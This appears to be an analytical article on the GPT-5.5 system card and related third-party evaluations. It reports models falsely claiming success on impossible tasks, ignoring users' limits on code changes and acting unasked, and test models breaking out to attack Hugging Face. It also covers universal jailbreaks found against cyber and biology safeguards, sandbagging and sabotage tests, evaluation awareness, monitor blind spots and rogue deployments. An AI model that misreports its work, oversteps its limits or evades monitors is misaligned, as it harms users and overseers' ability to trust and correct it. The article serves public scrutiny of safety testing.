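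The day after the release, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and bans add protection. He also objected, more broadly, that AISI can test a model but cannot make a company act on the results. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 without a successful retest is a good example.

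AISI does not appear to have since published a follow-up on whether GPT-5.5's safeguards were fixed. Its list of blog posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes its evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities but no later post on the safeguards. AISI may have checked them privately.

### Can breakable safeguards still reduce misuse?

In July, OpenAI wrote that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find. The need for six hours of expert work is enough to stop most casual users. A less skilled attacker might need much longer or never succeed, and would risk losing their account while trying. If OpenAI notices a jailbreak in use, it can block that jailbreak for everyone.

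This is a reasonable case for having safeguards, but it is stronger for people with limited skill and little money than for the attackers OpenAI worries about most. OpenAI's July threat model lists mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal operations, which could pay an expert for six hours of work. They could also open new accounts. Account enforcement depends partly on the monitor flagging suspicious conversations, so a jailbreak that gets past the monitor leaves OpenAI with less evidence for a ban.

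However, AISI's six hours may not be a fair measure of how long a real attacker would need. OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's safeguards AISI could see. In the later tests of GPT-5.6, AISI had the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. If AISI had similar help with GPT-5.5, an outsider without it would probably have taken longer.

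### The biology safeguards

In OpenAI's own tests of the biology safeguards, too, experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give prohibited help, but the reasoning monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked all the high-severity jailbreaks it had identified and verified. As in cybersecurity, this result covers only the attacks OpenAI knew about. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

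OpenAI opened a bug bounty on release day to look for attacks it had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to get answers to all five biology safety questions with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) reports a testing period of 28 April to 27 July, with only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app in scope.

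On 9 July, before that period ended, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. No results are publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that the safeguards held, because participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings.

### What happened with GPT-5.6

AISI's next round of tests gives the best indication of whether OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 would have been enough, although OpenAI had considerably strengthened its safeguards before those tests. It says the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, with some inconvenience to legitimate users. It also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a possible harmful answer, the system pauses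 the output for a separate check.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best jailbreak found, almost the same as its 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI's fixes.

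AISI still broke the safeguards, finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's 0% result was a real improvement against one attack, but it was not a reliable guide to how the system would do against AISI's attacks.

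AISI was able to break GPT-5.6's stronger safeguards, so GPT-5.5's final safeguards would probably have failed a proper retest too. That is less certain because AISI had extra access to GPT-5.6's safeguards and the two systems differ. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported before GPT-5.6's launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

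## Does the card show that GPT-5.5 is honest and stays within its instructions?

OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5.5 is somewhat more accurate than GPT-5.4 and better at undoing its own changes, but slightly more likely to go beyond what a user asked for. OpenAI found almost no severe misbehaviour. That finding is less certain than the figures suggest, because GPT-5.5 often wrote that it might be in a test and because OpenAI's monitor is less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

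### Factual errors

OpenAI tested accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with made-up numbers, that one model makes 20 claims in an answer and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. Its chance of making at least one error is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A second model has a 3.85% chance of getting each claim wrong, which is 23% lower, but it makes 26 claims. Its chance of making at least one error is also about 64%.

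In this example, "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer wrong claims. Read literally, the phrase can only be true if at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since accuracy can't go above 100%.

Someone who wants one fact from GPT-5.5 should therefore benefit more than someone who needs a whole answer without errors. Even the smaller gain may come partly from how the conversations were chosen. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that a test built from older models' failures should give any new model a small advantage.

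### Deleted work and unrequested actions

A coding agent that has to undo its changes must tell its own edits from those of the user, who may have been working on the same files. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this after long jobs. OpenAI reports one score for avoiding destructive actions in general and two from a harder test of undoing changes:

| Measure | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
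|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Undid changes perfectly | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.5 is much better than GPT-5.4 at undoing changes perfectly, but only slightly better at preserving the user's work. If the scores are shares of tasks, it still failed to preserve that work in 43% of them. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower, but a backup is still sensible for anyone who asks GPT-5.5 to clean up a shared folder.

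OpenAI also tested whether the model asks for confirmation before it acts on a user's computer. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for other actions, almost the same as GPT-5.4's scores. Mowshowitz worries that this caution may not extend to actions that nobody thought to test.

### Deception in ChatGPT

OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 deceives ordinary users by replaying real ChatGPT conversations, as it did for disallowed content. It found that some kinds of deception were more common than with GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less common.

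Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's chart that GPT-5.5 pretends to be human or gives overconfident answers more often than GPT-5.4, but is much less likely to present a partial answer as complete or to invent tool results. He considers the two models about equal overall if one compares GPT-5.5 with replayed GPT-5.4 conversations.

The rate of fabricated facts also appeared to rise. OpenAI thinks some of these cases may be false positives caused by the process that removes personal details from conversations. For example, the process might delete a name from the user's message, leading the grader to mark the name as fabricated when the model uses it. OpenAI promised to investigate. Mowshowitz argues that a company should assume the worst until it has checked a possible flaw in its own test, which seems right when the result might otherwise count against the model.

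Replayed GPT-5.4 conversations also gave different rates from GPT-5.4's real conversations, even though the model was the same, so small differences between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are weak evidence that the two models behave differently.

### Replaying OpenAI's own coding work

OpenAI ran a more demanding version of this study on recent internal coding tasks. It took the opening part of each recorded task and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue from the same point. An automated monitor then assigned the final turn to a category of misalignment and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

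Coding agents run commands that can change live systems, so OpenAI could not safely let the models act for real. It built a simulator to supply the tool responses that depended on information outside the code. The simulator had the exact state of the code at the time and a record of what had originally happened. When OpenAI asked a GPT-5.4 Thinking model to tell real trajectories from simulated ones, the model picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5 might still have noticed differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

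GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 across several categories, nearly always at low severity. OpenAI grouped the flagged cases by situation and behaviour, and people reviewed the groups. Three of the behaviours that became significantly more common were:

- treating work that already existed as its own
- ignoring a user's limits on what kinds of code changes to make
- taking action when the user had only asked a question

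One might expect these faults from a model built to keep going with little guidance. Mowshowitz suggests that GPT-5.5's greater readiness to act may explain the increase, but he still counts it as backsliding. Users who set a limit on changes are unlikely to care why the model ignored it.

Severity 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and OpenAI found no severity 4 cases. At that rate, an agent would produce about 100 severity 3 cases in a million turns. Finding no severity 4 cases doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had sampled 10,000 turns, for example, a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 would be consistent with finding none.

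Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says there is "no evidence of high severity misalignment" in GPT-5.5 or earlier models. That is hard to reconcile with any severity 3 cases, unless only severity 4 counts as high. OpenAI doesn't define severity 3 in the card, but Mowshowitz takes it to mean "actual big trouble".

Another limitation of the study is that the monitor rated only the final turn, so it could miss harm that builds up slowly over a long task in which each step looks reasonable.

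### What Apollo Research found

Apollo tested a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 for deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). It looked for "covert action", which it defines as strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing information that users or developers would consider important.

GPT-5.5 showed no deception on most of these tasks. The exception was an impossible programming task, where OpenAI reports that the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

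Most real coding tasks are possible, so the 29% rate of false reports can't be applied to all of GPT-5.5's coding work. The result is also consistent with the improvement in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.5 was less likely to pass off partial answers as complete, because the two tests put the model in different situations. But OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 as a model that can take over long jobs and check its own results. Users who rely on that checking may not find out that a job has failed, so a false report of success could do more damage than an obvious failure.

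The sandbagging results were better. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of its "deferred subversion" tasks, in which underperforming now could help a model pursue a different aim later. In another test, GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%.

GPT-5.5 often suspected that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed moderate or strong awareness of an alignment evaluation in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. In the test where the model had an incentive to score low, the figure was 52%, and in some samples the model identified it as a sandbagging or deception test. Without that incentive, the figure was zero, so the incentive itself apparently made the model suspect a test.

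If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it will do when it thinks nobody is. Test awareness casts much less doubt on the bad results, because a model that falsely claims success in a test could well do the same, or worse, outside one.

Still, test awareness can't easily explain the 99.6% score. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples with little or no stated awareness, accuracy in those samples would still be about 99.2%, assuming one answer per sample. So GPT-5.5 didn't start sandbagging when it said little or nothing about being tested. It might have recognised the test without writing that down, though, and we can't tell from these figures whether it did. Mowshowitz thinks tests of this kind are falling behind as models become more capable and descriptions of the tests reach their training data.

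Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage when told to attempt it, with a mean score of 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the strongest earlier checkpoints it tested. GPT-5.5 beat the human baseline on every hard sabotage task that had one. These results measure ability, not willingness, but they mean OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour and on its own monitoring. Overall, Apollo concluded that it had no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than with the earlier models.

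### Could OpenAI spot misbehaviour?

The 0.01% figure from the study of OpenAI's coding work includes only misbehaviour that the monitor recognises, so it depends on how good the monitor is. OpenAI found that the monitor detected 100% of cases in one sabotage test and 99.1% in another. On 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time.

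Mowshowitz describes the last result as the classifier working "20 times out of 21", but that would be 95.2%. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, so 97.6% corresponds to 205 of 210 classifications. The correction is slightly in OpenAI's favour, but the sample is only 21 transcripts. Even if a monitor caught all 21, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on similar cases would extend to about 13%.

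Mowshowitz's broader concern is justified. The monitor was less reliable at judging the severity of unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, although it usually still noticed a problem. OpenAI is developing extra review stages for unusual cases. Until those are in place, a low count of severe cases is better evidence about familiar kinds of misbehaviour than about new ones.

A monitor can also learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's reasoning was about as informative as that of other GPT-5 models. It was less informative on two health tests, and OpenAI concluded that both declines were real. On one, GPT-5.5 was more likely to adopt a patient's own diagnosis than its reasoning suggested. This is a small failure of honesty, because the reasoning left out something that influenced the answer.

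OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. It did so in 0.2% of very long chains of thought, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI finds this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning should have difficulty disguising it. Mowshowitz objects that GPT-5.5 may be ignoring the instructions even though it could follow them. The test can't rule this out, and the result would support OpenAI's conclusion only if the model were unable to comply.

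### Could GPT-5.5 cause serious harm inside OpenAI?

OpenAI says it has no current evidence that GPT-5.5 has the misaligned tendencies or "long-range autonomy" needed to cause serious harm inside the company, for example by copying itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotaging research. It bases its conclusion about autonomy on proxy tests such as Terminal-Bench, along with the model's limited ability to stay coherent and sustain a goal during internal use.

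GPT-5.5 did well on Terminal-Bench, which makes the test of little use here. A low score would have been good evidence that the model lacks autonomy, but a high score neither shows that it could carry out a secret plan for weeks nor rules that out. OpenAI also does not say what score would be a cause for concern. Its conclusion therefore depends mostly on what its staff saw during internal use, and the card contains no measurements or examples of that.

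OpenAI had already faced a dispute over this argument. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Midas Project argued that the model's High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

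OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. It said it was confident it had complied with the law, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies and expert judgement.

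Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks of autonomous work. According to Nolan, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's critics have the stronger case on the wording, because a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the framework's requirement, not an exemption from it. OpenAI's position is stronger for GPT-5.5 specifically, because it can still cite the replay study and Apollo's tests if the argument about autonomy fails.

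METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous autonomy, examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

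That is less reassuring than OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5, but the two are compatible because an agent could start a small rogue deployment and still fail to keep it going or do serious harm. METR's assessment period ended more than five weeks before GPT-5.5's release, and its conclusion covers the four companies together. METR also acknowledges that companies could withdraw silently or redact private information, and that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its decisions.

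Cheating soon made autonomy harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle depended heavily on how it treated the cheating.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and ran with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as the only other model involved, so the incident is not evidence that GPT-5.5 could have done the same.

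It does show that a model can cause serious trouble without a long-term plan of its own. According to Axios, OpenAI says the models acted this way because they were trying to complete the evaluations. GPT-5.5's habit of ignoring limits on code changes is a much milder example of putting the task ahead of the rules, but it suggests that OpenAI should treat low-severity overreach as more than an annoyance.

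### Is the card too thin?

Mowshowitz calls the card's testing "pretty thin". He thinks OpenAI would have noticed a very large jump in capabilities, or everyday misbehaviour bad enough to make the model much less useful. But he doubts that the tests would reliably find dangerous misalignment that doesn't show up in ordinary use. He thinks GPT-5.5 is unlikely to pose big new risks, but he bases this more on his general impression, including how people reacted to the model, than on the card.

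To OpenAI's credit, it didn't rely only on its own tests. Apollo tested specifically for strategic deception, which ordinary conversations might never reveal. OpenAI also published results that made GPT-5.5 look worse than its predecessor, including the false claims of success, the increase in low-severity misalignment and the monitor's weakness on unfamiliar cases. It could have left these out if it had wanted only to advertise the model.

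Publishing bad results makes OpenAI's account of its tests more credible, but does little to address a complaint about gaps in the testing. Apollo's work addresses that complaint better, though Apollo examined only one checkpoint, which often identified its tasks as possible tests. Mowshowitz would like AI companies to run all of one another's evaluations, which would cover more kinds of misbehaviour and allow comparisons between GPT-5.5 and rival models. A commenter on his post warned that sharing tests more widely would make them more likely to leak into training data, which could make future models better at recognising them.
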